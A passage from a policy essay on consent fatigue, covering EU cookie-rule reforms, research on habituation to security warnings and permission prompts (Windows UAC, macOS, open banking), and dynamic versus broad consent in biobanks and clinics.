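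Levinson and Pozen think the public has lost confidence in consent. They say they know of no polling data on this, and instead cite signs of discontent from different areas of law. They list four possible responses: lower the standard for consent, abandon consent, strengthen the rules that protect it, or address the background conditions that make it weak. They think changing the consent rules alone will typically fail to protect vulnerable people. On cookies, the EU has spent the past year choosing between abandoning consent and strengthening the rules that protect it.

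### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's laws on data, privacy and cybersecurity. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission said its changes to the cookie rules were meant to "limit consent fatigue". Consent would remain the main condition for access to a person's device, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, but the proposal would change how and how often sites ask for it.

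Two new articles of the GDPR would make the main changes. Article 88a would let people refuse cookies with a single button. After a refusal, a site could not ask again for six months (LexBlog, 2025). According to PPC Land, this ban applies only to requests for the same purpose, so a site could still ask about a different one. Article 88b would let people set a preference once in their browser, which would send it to each website as a machine-readable signal. Websites would have to respect the signal. Media companies would be exempt, according to consentmanager's *Understanding the Digital Omnibus*, a guide by a firm that sells consent tools.

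The single button addresses a problem found in the experiment by Nouwens and colleagues, where hiding the option to refuse had a large effect. The waiting period limits repetition. If a site may ask Dana only once every six months, it can ask her twice in a year, and the chance that she agrees at least once falls from almost 100 percent to 19 percent.

Browser signals would go further, because most of the requests would never appear. The best evidence for them comes from Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, who used their experimental data to estimate how well off people would be under different rules. They found that choosing once in the browser would benefit people much more than any improvement to the banners, because it saves the time people spend on repeated decisions. Among rules that still require a decision for each site, the best in their estimates was a banner that shows every option clearly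 and counts dismissing it as acceptance. This saves time and suits the many people who would accept anyway. But EU law does not recognise silence as consent, and someone who closes a banner to read an article has not authorised anything.

Voluntary signals have a poor record. Browsers began to offer a "Do Not Track" setting around 2010, and most websites ignored it. California has since made websites honour a browser signal that opts users out of the sale or sharing of their data, and from January 2027 it will require browsers to offer such a setting. The Californian signal is easier to design than the European one because it only has to carry a refusal. A signal accepting every website's request would hardly count as the specific consent that the GDPR requires.

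The governments of the member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, have rejected the signals. A Council draft dropped Article 88b in June 2026 but kept the one-click refusal and the six-month wait. On 21 October the governments' ambassadors agreed on a final negotiating position, which strikes out both articles and leaves the cookie rules in the ePrivacy Directive. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council text lists 6 cookie purposes that would need no consent*, sets out the exemptions in the new text:

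- transmitting data over a network
- providing a service that the user asked for
- counting a site's own audience
- measuring the audience of media
- technical security
- measuring how contextual advertisements perform

Storing or reading the information must be "solely related to and strictly necessary for" one of these purposes, and the site may not reuse the data for anything else. Ad measurement, for example, may not involve data about what the person did on other sites or earlier visits.

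The governments also shortened the waiting period. A site would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) describes the wait as applying after a yes as well. Germany wanted three months, with exceptions that would let sites ask sooner, and voted against the Council's position along with Austria and Estonia. A four-month wait would let a site ask Dana three times in a year, with a 27 percent chance of getting a yes, while a three-month wait would let it ask four times and raise the chance to 34 percent.

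None of this is law as of December 2026. The Parliament must adopt its own position before it can negotiate with the Council, and Rudl reports that the Parliament expects to do so in February 2027. Its members are divided and have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. The privacy group noyb rated 248 of the centre-right EPP group's amendments as weakening privacy, according to Rijo. Until the two institutions agree on a text, the existing rules apply, and they set no fixed period that a site must wait before asking again after someone refuses.

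### Objections from publishers and privacy groups

Businesses have focused on the browser signals. In an open letter published by the French association Alliance Digitale (2026), the digital industry warns that moving people's privacy choices to browsers would strengthen the large platforms and could have severe consequences for publishers, and asks for an assessment of these effects before any change. In a joint position with other business chambers, the Polish employers' confederation Lewiatan (2026) also warns against new gatekeepers, and wants to revise the six-month wait. It accepts that frequent, inconsistent banners have caused widespread consent fatigue, but denies that browser signals would solve the problem.

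The worry about gatekeepers is reasonable. Whoever designs the browser's settings screen would decide how one very important question is laid out, and the banner experiments show how much layout can influence the answer. A company that owns both a browser and an advertising business would have a conflict of interest. However, *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026) reports that Google, which owns the most widely used browser, also lobbied against the signals. Google may expect automatic refusals to cost its advertising business more than control over the settings would bring in. Publishers could lose advertising income for the same reason. That loss would matter, but it depends on people refusing once refusal is easy, so it is a weak argument that people's present consent reflects what they want.

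Consumer and privacy groups want the signals back. BEUC (2026), which represents European consumer organisations, calls them one of the few parts of the package that would simplify anything for consumers. Nineteen digital rights groups asked lawmakers in September to restore them. *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (Rijo, 2026) reports that these groups want the signals to be binding for each company and each purpose. People could then let a newspaper measure its audience but refuse to let an advertising network build a profile. They would also have to make some of the decisions that a single setting was supposed to spare them.

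EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights organisations, supports the aim of making refusals last longer but is wary of the exemptions. It wanted the cookie rules to stay in the ePrivacy Directive, as they do in the Council's version, and asked that access without consent be kept within narrow limits that outsiders can verify. Rudl expects the Council's longer list of exemptions to remove some banners but make tracking easier in some cases. Visitors who would have refused to be counted would no longer see a banner that lets them refuse.

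## Computer security warnings and permission renewals

Researchers who study computer warnings, unlike those who ran the cookie experiments, have varied how often people see the same message and measured the effect on their attention, and sometimes on their answers. Microsoft, Apple and the UK's financial regulator have also had to decide how often people should give permission, and all three later changed their original decisions.

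### How attention falls

In an earlier study that Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) cite in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, 81 percent of participants ignored a download warning, and more than half of those blamed their daily exposure to warnings. But people can be wrong about why they overlooked something, so Vance and colleagues used two measures of habituation that don't rely on self-report. A brain scanner shows how strongly visual areas respond to an image, and the response weakens when the person has seen the image before. An eye tracker counts fixations, the brief moments when the gaze rests on one spot, and people make fewer of them on a familiar picture. In the theory the researchers use, the brain automatically compares each image with a stored model of earlier ones and responds less when they match.

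*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) found that people's visual processing of a warning dropped sharply after only the second exposure and fell further with later ones.

Vance and colleagues scanned 15 people from an American university on five consecutive days while tracking their eye movements. Each day, participants saw 40 warnings four times each, for three seconds at a time, and rated how serious the warnings were. The researchers mixed in pictures of ordinary software, some of them new each day, to distinguish habituation from tiredness.

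The average number of fixations fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth, a drop of about a fifth. Within a day, each further showing of a warning reduced the number by about a quarter of a fixation. A night's rest restored 0.37 of a fixation, roughly half of the decline over a day's four showings, so the average fell over the week. The brain scans also showed partial recovery on the second, third and fourth days, but no significant recovery on the fifth.

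This is direct evidence that repetition reduces attention. But the sample is small, few people see 160 warnings a day, and the participants didn't have to make any decisions. Someone might barely glance at a familiar warning and still respond to it correctly, as drivers do with a stop sign.

### Three weeks of requests on people's own phones

Vance and colleagues therefore ran a field experiment that measured decisions. They built an app store and told students that it had no connection with the research team. On each of 15 weekdays, the students installed three apps on their own Android phones and ranked them. Before each download, a message listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record through the microphone at any time, or sell their browsing data. They tested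 the students on these four permissions and warned that anyone who reviewed too many dangerous apps might lose course credit, although the apps were actually safe.

The 102 students in the final analysis saw fewer than five of these messages a day on average. Students whose message always looked the same refused 87 percent of dangerous requests at the start but only 55 percent after three weeks. For students whose message kept changing in appearance, sometimes with an animation, the refusal rate fell only to 76 percent. Students were also more likely to refuse after a break of at least a day.

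No student was harmed by saying yes, so some may have reasonably concluded that the warnings were empty. Vance and colleagues reply that this was equally true of the students who saw the changing message, so the 21-point gap between the groups must come from the message's design. Their reply doesn't explain why refusals also fell by 11 points in that group. Reasonable distrust of the warnings could account for part of the decline in both groups.

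It is also unclear how far these approvals went against the students' own wishes, because the researchers had decided which permissions counted as dangerous. In a survey at the end, students rated their concern about the dangerous permissions at 6.0 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.0 for harmless ones such as setting an alarm. This suggests that they had increasingly granted the dangerous permissions more from inattention than because they had stopped minding them. But students might be expected to report concern after spending three weeks under instructions to avoid these permissions.

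Habituation also spreads between different kinds of message. In the online experiment in *The Fog of Warnings*, people who had got used to a frequent non-security notification paid less attention to a one-time security warning and were less likely to follow it. How much habituation carried over depended on how alike the two messages looked. A company that rarely asks for anything can therefore lose its users' attention if its messages look like other companies' frequent ones.

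Changing the appearance of every message has the drawback of attracting attention regardless of what the message is about. Chloe, who approved a payroll file after forty-nine invoices, needed a prompt that looked different when the type of file changed. A prompt that changed at random would have drawn as much attention to her forty-eighth invoice as to the payroll file.

### Making people look at the part that matters

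In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested dialogs that direct attention to one important line. They paid people to review online games. One game's website then showed what looked like a Windows dialog asking to install Microsoft's Silverlight plug-in. The dialog listed the publisher as "Microsoft Corporation" for some participants and "Miicr0s0ft Corporation" for others. Some versions of the dialog highlighted the publisher's name and blocked the install button for five seconds, or blocked it until the participant had retyped the name.

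Each participant saw the dialog once and later tried to pick the publisher's name from a list. Their answers show which participants installed the fake software unknowingly and which could identify the fake publisher but had installed its software anyway.

| Dialog | Installed the fake, could not name its publisher | Installed the fake, could name its publisher | Installed the genuine plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|
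| Ordinary | 51% | 10% | 63% |
| Highlighted name and five-second delay | 15% | 17% | 60% |
| Retyping the name | 8% | 24% | 60% |

These figures are the best evidence on whether inattentive people would have chosen differently if they had paid attention. Having to retype the name cut installations of the fake plug-in from 61 to 32 percent overall but hardly affected installations of the genuine one, so the extra work alone did not put people off. For about three in ten people, looking at the name apparently changed their answer.

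But about a quarter of those who had to retype the name could identify it and installed the software anyway. Some of them may have copied the letters without thinking about what they meant. In pilot tests, people who had noticed the misspelling often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software, so they may have misjudged the risk even though they were paying attention.

A second experiment shows that requiring effort can also stop people from agreeing to things they would have been happy to allow. When a game asked for access to every file on the computer, 51 percent of participants agreed in the ordinary dialog and 7 percent agreed when they had to retype the request. But retyping also cut agreement to a harmless request to store a website cookie from 57 to 23 percent. The retyping groups had only about 30 people each, so the exact figures are uncertain.

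Neither experiment involved repetition. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested it by asking 872 people to answer as many identical dialogs as they could in five minutes, with "Yes" as the only working button. Halfway through, a line of text in the dialog changed from a count of the dialogs to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. Only 14 percent of people with the ordinary dialog pressed "No" the first time the instruction appeared, and most never did. With designs that delayed the "Yes" button or made people interact with the line, between 44 and 74 percent pressed "No" the first time.

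Everyone in that experiment had already seen many dialogs, so it couldn't show how much repetition had reduced their attention. A follow-up by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014), *Harder to Ignore?*, added groups that saw few dialogs before the change. With the ordinary dialog, more repetition cut to a third the share of people who responded to the change. Some of the attention-directing designs also lost part of their effect, but the two that made people interact with the changing text did not.

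This is encouraging for anyone who has to design a prompt that people will see often, and the added time can be small. In the 2013 experiment, people first took 37 seconds to work out a design that required them to swipe the mouse across the text, but with practice they took less than five. The design still added three or four seconds to each dialog, so forty prompts in an afternoon would take two to three extra minutes. The experiments were too short to show whether the effect would last through a year of such afternoons, and they used a meaningless task. The studies that gave people a realistic choice showed them the dialog only once, and the field study that repeated a realistic choice told students what to answer. None of these studies measured how often a habitual yes differs from what the same person would have chosen freely with full attention.

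Repetition may do most of its damage early. In the five-minute experiment, people who had seen the ordinary dialog about 22 times noticed the instruction about as rarely as people who had seen it much more often (13 against 14 percent). This could explain why Farronato, Fradkin and Lin found no evidence that frequent pop-ups increase choice fatigue, since their participants were already used to cookie banners.

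### User Account Control in Windows

Microsoft introduced User Account Control (UAC) in Windows Vista. It dims the screen and asks for approval before a program changes the system, for example by installing software. Fathi (2008) published the company's data on these prompts in *User Account Control*, while Microsoft was planning Windows 7. In Vista's first months, half of all sessions included at least one prompt. A session lasted from logging on to logging off, or at most 24 hours. Consumers with administrator rights approved 89 percent of the prompts, and Fathi worried that people were answering out of habit.

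A high approval rate doesn't prove this, because many prompts followed something the user had just done, and yes is nearly always the right answer to those. One user complained of being asked about "what I just told the computer to do". A lab study gives better evidence. Only 13 percent of its participants could say specifically why they were seeing a prompt, and some did not remember seeing one at all. New designs that showed where a file came from and asked a clearer question raised the figure to 83 percent, but Fathi does not report whether this better understanding changed anyone's answer.

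After the first major update to Windows Vista, prompts appeared in only a third of sessions, but people approved 91 percent of them. So asking less often did not make people refuse more. Perhaps the remaining requests were mostly legitimate, or people were already in the habit of approving.

Part of this reduction came from developers rewriting programs to work without administrator rights, and the number of different programs and tasks that caused prompts fell from 775,312 to 168,149. A user loses nothing when a prompt disappears in this way, because the program no longer runs with the rights that the prompt was for.

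Windows 7 went further and, by default, stopped asking about some changes that did need administrator rights. According to Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)*, it no longer prompted people who changed Windows' own settings. *Update on UAC* (DeVaan, 2009) compared testers who had this default with testers who saw every prompt. People found more than two prompts in a session irritating, and they saw that many in 1 session in 24 under the new default and in about 1 in 7 with every prompt. The two groups had similar rates of malware, but DeVaan does not say how many testers there were or how long the comparison lasted, so it could have missed a small difference.

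The company also hoped people would think harder about the remaining prompts. Microsoft's *The Long-Term Impact of User Account Control* gives this argument, then adds, "Or so the theory goes." The experiments on habituation partly support the theory, since attention recovers after a pause. But the recovery is incomplete, and Vista's approval rate did not fall when its prompts became rarer.

In *Evolving the Windows User Model*, spoofy (2025), a pseudonymous member of a Microsoft security team, writes that allowing some changes without a prompt opened "a huge hole" in Windows security. Attackers could hijack a trusted Windows program and gain its administrator rights without the user seeing anything. A new feature, Administrator protection, removes most of these exceptions, so its users will see more prompts than before, though "many fewer than the Vista days".

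Windows will also soon prompt people when an app tries to use their files, camera or microphone, as phones do, according to Microsoft's *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* (2026). People will be able to see which apps have access and revoke it later. For people who click through prompts out of habit, this later review may offer more protection than the prompt, because they can do it when they aren't in the middle of another task.

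### Screen recording on the Mac

Apple has asked Mac users to renew a permission they have already given, whereas a UAC prompt concerns something a program is about to do. In 2024, test versions of macOS Sequoia asked people every week whether apps that record the screen could continue. On Apple's developer forum, in *macOS Sequoia adds weekly permission prompt for screenshot and screen recording apps*, one user objected that they relied on six such apps, trusted all of them, and wanted an "always allow" button. Weekly prompts for six apps would add up to 312 a year, not counting the extra ones after a restart.

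Before the release, Apple changed the interval to a month in response to user feedback, according to MacRumors' *macOS Sequoia Will Require Users to Update Screen Recording App Permissions Monthly* (2024). This cut the six apps' prompts to 72 a year. TidBITS's *Apple Reduces Excessive Sequoia Permission Requests, Shifts to Monthly* said the prompts were still unnecessary and bad for security. With macOS 15.1 that October, Apple said people would see fewer prompts for apps they used regularly and had already accepted, according to MacRumors' *Apple Tweaks Screen Recording App Permissions to Decrease Popup Frequency* (2024).

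The wording probably did not help, since the prompt said that an app was "requesting to bypass the system private window picker", and one TidBITS reader admitted to not knowing what this meant. The University of Michigan's *New Alerts in MacOS Sequoia Regarding Screensharing or Finding a Local Device* lists the prompt's two buttons as "Allow for One Month" and "Open System Settings". People could agree with one click but had to find the right setting to refuse. Cookie banners that hide the "reject" button have the same flaw.

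A renewal can still help someone who would always say yes to the apps they know, because it may reveal a recording app that they have forgotten about or that someone else installed. Apple's later change makes more sense for that purpose than a longer interval. Regular use is fairly good evidence that a person still wants an app to have access, so Apple can focus the prompts on apps that people may have stopped thinking about.

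### Ninety days in open banking

Windows users who were tired of security prompts mostly kept approving them. In British open banking, having to renew consent led customers to stop giving it, which is what biobank researchers mean by fatigue.

Open banking lets people share their bank data with other companies' services, such as a budgeting app that shows several accounts together. Under EU rules that applied from September 2019, and that the UK kept after leaving the EU, customers had to prove their identity to their bank again every 90 days, or the app lost access to new data. Someone with accounts at three banks had to do this at each one.

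The companies behind these apps complained that they were losing customers at each renewal. If one customer in ten failed to renew each time, about a third would be gone after four renewals, or roughly a year.

In November 2021 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority decided that customers who share their bank data with an app would no longer have to confirm their identity with the bank every 90 days. Instead, the app would ask them whether they still wanted to share their data, and would have to stop collecting it if they did not confirm. The EU kept the identity check but later lengthened the interval to 180 days.

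The British change separated checking a customer's identity from checking that they still wanted the service, which the old rule had combined. Logging in to a bank proves who someone is, but only indirectly shows whether they still want a budgeting app. Some customers who dropped out had probably stopped using the app, and for them the old rule worked well because it stopped the company from reading their transactions. Others wanted the service but forgot to renew or gave up at the login screen. A count of lapsed connections doesn't distinguish between these groups. It would help to know how many customers reconnected soon afterwards, because they had probably never meant to leave.

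Whether fatigue leads people to consent or to let their consent lapse depends largely on what happens when they do nothing. If a website asks Dana again after every refusal, she will almost certainly agree eventually, while a budgeting app that requires customers to renew their consent every 90 days will lose some who never decided to refuse.

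## Research participation: asking once or asking each time

Medical researchers, like the companies behind budgeting apps, have to deal with people who don't reply. If someone gave a blood sample ten years ago and hasn't answered a letter since, may the research continue?

Biobanks and long-running health studies keep samples for purposes that nobody knows at the start. The CHRIS study in South Tyrol, Italy, stores blood and urine for 30 years. When it began recruiting in 2011, its staff could not have told participants about the COVID-19 research the team would take up during the pandemic. Kaye, Whitley and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic consent*, explain that going back to participants for new consent takes time and money, and that researchers lose participants they can no longer find.

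### Four ways of asking

Suppose Ingrid gives a blood sample to a biobank and lets it use her medical records. For thirty years, researchers on ten projects a year want to use both.

Under specific consent, the researchers behind each project write to Ingrid, describe what they want to find out, and wait for her answer. She gets 300 letters. If she doesn't reply to one, that project goes ahead without her data.

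Under broad consent, the biobank asks Ingrid once. It tells her what kinds of research it supports and how an ethics committee reviews each project, and she agrees to future projects that follow those rules. She may get a newsletter, but she never has to answer it, and her data stay in use until she withdraws. Wallace and Miola (2021) write in *Adding dynamic consent to a longitudinal cohort study* that UK Biobank has used this model successfully.

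Critics object that Ingrid has not agreed to anything in particular. The Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics (2016) describes this as a complaint about consent to unknown projects "x, y, z". It also gives the usual answer, that a donor can know the framework even if nobody knows the projects. That answer fits Faden and Beauchamp's view that an authorisation can be general.

Under dynamic consent, Ingrid gets an account on a website. In the version that Kaye and colleagues describe, she can read about current research, choose which kinds of study may use her sample, and change her choices at any time. Software attaches these choices to her data, so a laboratory that receives the data also receives the limits on its use. She also decides whether the biobank asks her about every project, only about some kinds, or not at all for a while. Other writers use the term more narrowly. *Consent,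 ethics and genetic biobanks* defines it as going back to participants every time someone proposes a new use, which would bring back Ingrid's 300 requests.

Under meta consent, which Ploug and Holm proposed, Ingrid first chooses how researchers should ask for her consent. She might give universities broad consent to use her hospital records, require a separate request whenever a company wants her genetic data, and refuse some uses outright. *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data* describes a test of a smartphone app for this in Denmark. In it, Ploug and Holm give four reasons for keeping consent. Consent lets people reject a project whose purpose they dislike, protect themselves from harms such as stigma, guard their privacy, and keep trusting the doctors who hold their records. But they also think seeking consent for every project could impede valuable research,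 and their argument about routinised consent applies to Ingrid's 300 requests too.

*Ethical Issues in Consent for the Reuse of Data* reports Manson's objection that meta consent leaves future uses as unknowable as before. This is a problem for the parts of Ingrid's plan that rely on broad consent, but less so for her genetic data, because the company's request would describe an actual project. Her plan could still fail if a new kind of use fits none of her categories, and standing permissions for AI agents have the same problem.

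### How people used the choices

*Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022) describes the first population-based biobank study to use dynamic consent. Participants answer the consent questions on a screen at the study centre. To take part, they must say yes to some of them, such as giving blood and letting the study store it. They can answer five others freely and change their answers later, online or by phone. These cover sharing data with research partners, sharing data through databases, further contact, individual results, and what happens to the samples if the participant dies or loses capacity.

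Between 2011 and 2018, 22 of the 13,393 participants changed an answer, or about 1 in 600. The options were still useful, because people used them when the study asked them to choose. Almost everyone agreed to data sharing, but about 14 percent wanted the study to anonymise or destroy their samples and data if they died or lost capacity.

*Evaluation of CTRL* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a dynamic consent website offered to people in an Australian genetic study of heart disease. Of the 226 who heard about it when they joined the study, 35 registered and 66 turned it down. Of the 474 whom researchers emailed later, 56 registered. Most users logged in only once, and nobody came back to change an answer.

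Fifty-eight of the 91 users had asked only to be told whenever the study shared their data for new research. The team later emailed 50 of them to say it had done so, and none of the 50 logged back in. They may have been satisfied with the news or may not have read it.

The largest recent evaluation covers Mackenzie's Mission, an Australian project that tested couples for their chance of having a child with a severe genetic condition. Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing*, report that 18,212 people could answer ten optional questions about future research and 23.5 percent did. The rest gave broad consent on a different page.

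Most of the people in this apparent large majority for broad consent never saw the questions. Nearly everyone enrolled through a website that put the questions on an optional page, below the section for test results, and seven in ten website users never opened that page. Another 86 people, most of whom had technical trouble with the website, used a form that showed the questions during enrolment, and 87 percent of them answered, although the questions were still optional. The low response is therefore probably better explained by where the website put the questions than by a lack of interest in control.

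Of the people who answered, 78 percent would let universities use their samples and data, but only 34 percent would let commercial organisations do so. If those who never opened the page feel the same way, a broad consent that covers companies permits something most of them would not have agreed to separately. Self-selection by wary people probably doesn't explain much of these results, because in a pilot group of 132 people, who all answered with a member of staff beside them, 69 percent of the answers were yes, compared with 66 percent overall.

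Participants in Mackenzie's Mission changed their answers far more often than those in CHRIS, with 282 people making 1,785 changes, but most of this was people finishing the form rather than changing their minds. Four-fifths of the changes turned an "Unsure" into a yes or a no, and only 14 percent turned a yes into a no or the reverse. About 60 percent of the changes made on the website came within an hour of the person's first answer.

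Some events did make people reconsider. Forty-two people made changes in the week after they received their test results, and 43 did so after receiving a warning by email that the website would close and their choices would become final. News of a large data breach at a phone company had no visible effect.

Participants who never change their consent settings may still have changed their minds. Wallace and Miola cite evidence that biobank participants' initial preferences don't reliably predict their long-term views. Someone who consented in 2011 might refuse today but have forgotten that she can change her answer, so her consent stays in force.

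In these examples, the researchers mostly waited for participants to come back. The CHRIS team also approached people about two further studies during the recruitment years, and 77 and 86 percent took part. These rates are high, and the studies may have required more of people than leaving a stored sample available. But if every reuse of data needed new consent, a project with similar rates would lose 14 to 23 percent of its donors, including some who had no objection and just didn't reply.

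### Respect or burden

Steinsbekk, Myskja and Solberg (2013), in *Broad consent versus dynamic consent in biobank research*, conclude that broad consent is a good ethical solution for long-term biobanks. One of their objections to dynamic consent is that it turns the ethical review of research into a task for individuals. A committee can study a whole project and call on experts, whereas Ingrid would have to judge it from a short description on her phone. They also fear that dynamic consent would encourage the "therapeutic misconception", in which participants believe that the research is meant to treat them. Regular messages about one's own sample could easily give that impression.

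The Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics (2013), discussing their paper, points to an imbalance between researchers, who could come and go as they liked, and hundreds of thousands of donors, who would serve for life as "ethical gate-keepers", each with their own login.

Kaye and colleagues also respond to the objection that asking people "over and over again" about both serious and trivial developments fails to respect those who prefer to take part passively, and may tire them until their consent means less. They say this misdescribes dynamic consent. Ingrid can use the website to give broad consent, turn off updates, and return years later if she becomes interested. She can also withdraw from one kind of research without leaving the biobank, which broad consent often doesn't allow.

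This reply largely answers the objection about burden, but it also narrows the disagreement. If dynamic consent includes the option of broad consent, both sides would let Ingrid take part without hearing from anyone. Steinsbekk and colleagues would also borrow some of dynamic consent's methods of communication. The main remaining question is which arrangement is the default, and Mackenzie's Mission suggests that most people will keep it. Sheehan, Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research*, identify the implicit case for dynamic consent as the greater choice and control it gives participants, but the seven in ten people who never open a page of choices get very little of either.

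Mascalzoni and colleagues argue from their decade with CHRIS that dynamic consent does not overwhelm participants, and that warnings about consent fatigue mostly reflect a misconception. Their experience is weak evidence because CHRIS asks people to consent to whole areas of research, such as cardiovascular health, and doesn't need new consent for every project within them. Neither CHRIS nor the two Australian projects sent anyone hundreds of requests, so they can't show whether people would stop consenting if they received that many.

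Participants' preferences in surveys depend on which alternatives they are offered, so surveys don't settle what participants want either. Haas and colleagues cite one review in which 71 percent of participants preferred detailed choices, and an older one in which Americans supported broad consent only when it was the only option. *Willingness to participate in a personalized health cohort* found that many respondents in Switzerland favoured general consent, provided they could withdraw at any time.

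On this evidence, a few detailed questions at enrolment would probably do more for most people than a long series of later requests. People are most likely to answer at enrolment, so researchers could learn then who objects to commercial use, for example. The questions would need to explain what commercial research involves, since Haas and colleagues suspect that some people would allow more of it if they knew. Researchers could then send notices about each new use without asking for a reply. In Mackenzie's Mission, 57.5 percent of those who answered wanted such notices.

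Detailed choices may also keep wary people in a study. Nineteen people who answered the questions in Mackenzie's Mission belonged to couples who had contacted staff with concerns about their data. They said no to 62 percent of the questions, compared with 27 percent for all respondents, but they still took part. Some of them might have left if the study had offered only a single broad consent.

### Consent as a ritual

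Both sides of this dispute expect people to decide about research by considering what researchers tell them. Sociologists who have interviewed participants often find that people decide on some other basis. Their findings support the charge that research consent is largely a ritual that people perform because the occasion calls for it, whatever the form contains.

For *Empty ethics*, Corrigan (2003) interviewed 26 people in seven drug trials. In one trial, a quarter of the men would receive a placebo, but most believed they would certainly get an active drug. Nearly all the healthy volunteers had come for the money and were unlikely to refuse by the time they saw a consent form, so the procedure was "very much a formality" for them. A woman with breast cancer recalled telling her doctor, "it's up to you, if you think it will do me good".

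Corrigan uses "empty ethics" to mean a theory of consent that leaves out illness, trust and the customs of the clinic, as if a person decided alone with only the facts. Corrigan criticises this theory but does not think consent is worthless. Patients with high blood pressure found it a welcome change to be able to choose a trial, because they hoped for closer monitoring or a drug with fewer side effects.

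Felt, Bister and colleagues (2009), in *Refusing the information paradigm*, studied patients who donated skin left over from surgery. These patients saw themselves as part of a larger system of solidarity and viewed scientific progress positively. They also treated hospital routines as "a necessary passage point" on the way to good treatment. Someone who signs to get through these routines might sign the next form just as readily. In *‘A No‐Brainer, but Not a Simple Decision’* (2026), an interview study of tissue donation by patients with rare tumours, one participant was no longer sure what they had agreed to after signing "so many bits of paper".

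But a ritual can still matter to the people who take part in it. At a wedding, everyone knows what the couple will say, but by asking, the registrar acknowledges that the marriage is up to them, and a no would stop the ceremony. Research consent can work in the same way. The placenta donors who signed without reading, because they trusted the researcher, still did not think the written information was unnecessary. *The ethical tool of informed consent* (2020), a study of trials for Parkinson's disease, describes consent as a process through which staff and participants come to trust each other.

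Doctors invited one of Corrigan's interviewees to join a trial soon after his heart attack, while he was in pain. He found this "too much" to ask and said he wouldn't have minded if they had gone ahead without his consent. But because they asked, he could put off his answer, talk to his wife, and agree the next day.

The comparison with a wedding fails when people don't believe they can say no. A patient who sees the form as a step towards good treatment may expect worse treatment after refusing, even if the staff would never do that. All 25 people whom Desprès and Mamzer (2023) interviewed for *Get this thing out of my body!* readily accepted that a biobank might keep a tumour sample, citing their trust in research institutions and their wish to help improve treatment. Those are good reasons, but unanimous agreement can't rule out a fear of worse treatment or show what would have happened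 to someone who refused. The study of patients with rare tumours suggests that consent materials should present refusal and agreement as equally normal. Staff could also give patients the research form separately from the forms required for treatment, so that they notice which signature is optional.

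## Consent forms and repeated treatment in clinics

Patients can refuse to sign a research consent form and still get treatment, but they usually can't have an operation without signing the form for it. Many patients doubt that these treatment forms exist for their benefit. Akkad, Jackson and colleagues (2006), in *Patients' perceptions of written consent*, surveyed 732 women who had recently had obstetric or gynaecological surgery at a large teaching hospital. Of these women, 46 percent thought the form's main function was to protect the hospital, 68 percent thought it let doctors take control, and only 41 percent thought it made their wishes known.

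### What patients think they are signing

In *The consent process*, Doherty, Stavropoulou and colleagues (2015) heard similar views when they interviewed 35 cancer patients and 19 of their relatives and friends at an English hospital before, during and after chemotherapy. Most assumed that a signed form would prevent them from suing if something went wrong. About a quarter believed they had to sign for treatment to go ahead. One woman described the alternative as "you go home unsigned and die", and nobody had refused.

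Doherty and colleagues conclude that patients appear to feel coerced into signing. But much of that pressure came from the cancer and would have been there without any form. Patients also valued the chance to ask questions, and one man said a consultation he had expected to last 20 minutes took over an hour. Some patients may have made a real decision in the consultation and then treated the signature as paperwork.

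Believing that a signature is final is harmful because patients won't use a right to withdraw that they don't know they have. In *Knowledge of surgical informed consent and associated factors*, a survey of 372 obstetric and gynaecological patients in Jimma, Ethiopia, only 19.9 percent said they could change their mind after signing. More than half (58.1 percent) thought that signing removed their right to compensation. Some answers contradict each other. About 78 percent agreed that a doctor may depart from the form at will, and 92 percent agreed that a doctor may not do so except to save a life, so at least two-thirds agreed with both. A tendency to agree with any statement would inflate the compensation figure. It would also inflate the share who said they could change their mind, so the low figure for that question is more convincing.

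The form may also have little influence on the decision. Agozzino, Borrelli and colleagues (2019), in *Does written informed consent adequately inform surgical patients?*, interviewed patients after surgery in nine Italian hospitals. Everyone who had received a form had signed it, personally or through a delegate. Of the 444 people who answered a question about influence, 69.6 percent said that neither the form nor the conversation had affected their decision to go ahead. Among the 135 who had been influenced, two-thirds credited the conversation and three people credited the form. Because the study interviewed only people who had had surgery, these figures leave out anyone who read the form and decided against it.

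### How much patients understand

The best evidence on how well people understand what they consent to comes from clinical trials. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, reviewed 14 studies that tested what people knew about a trial they had been asked to join. They think patients in ordinary treatment probably understand no more than the people in these studies, because researchers may explain a trial more thoroughly than doctors explain routine care.

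In the studies that asked about the right to withdraw, between 63 and 100 percent of participants knew they had it. The share who knew the risks ranged from 7 percent, in a malaria vaccine study in Mali, to 100 percent, among Italian patients who could look up the answers in the form. These ranges tell us little because the tests differed so much, so comparisons within a single study are more useful. In one study of 50 American cancer patients, 90 percent knew they could withdraw, but only 20 percent understood that the benefits were uncertain and that taking part carried extra risks. Over 30 percent did not know they had alternatives. In an earlier meta-analysis, Tam and colleagues' *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, only 54.9 percent of participants could name even one risk.

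The right to withdraw is probably easier to remember because it is the same in every trial and takes one sentence to explain. This is fairly reassuring for repeated treatments, because a patient who has forgotten the risks but knows she can stop after any session still has some control over what happens to her. A surgical patient can withdraw only before the operation.

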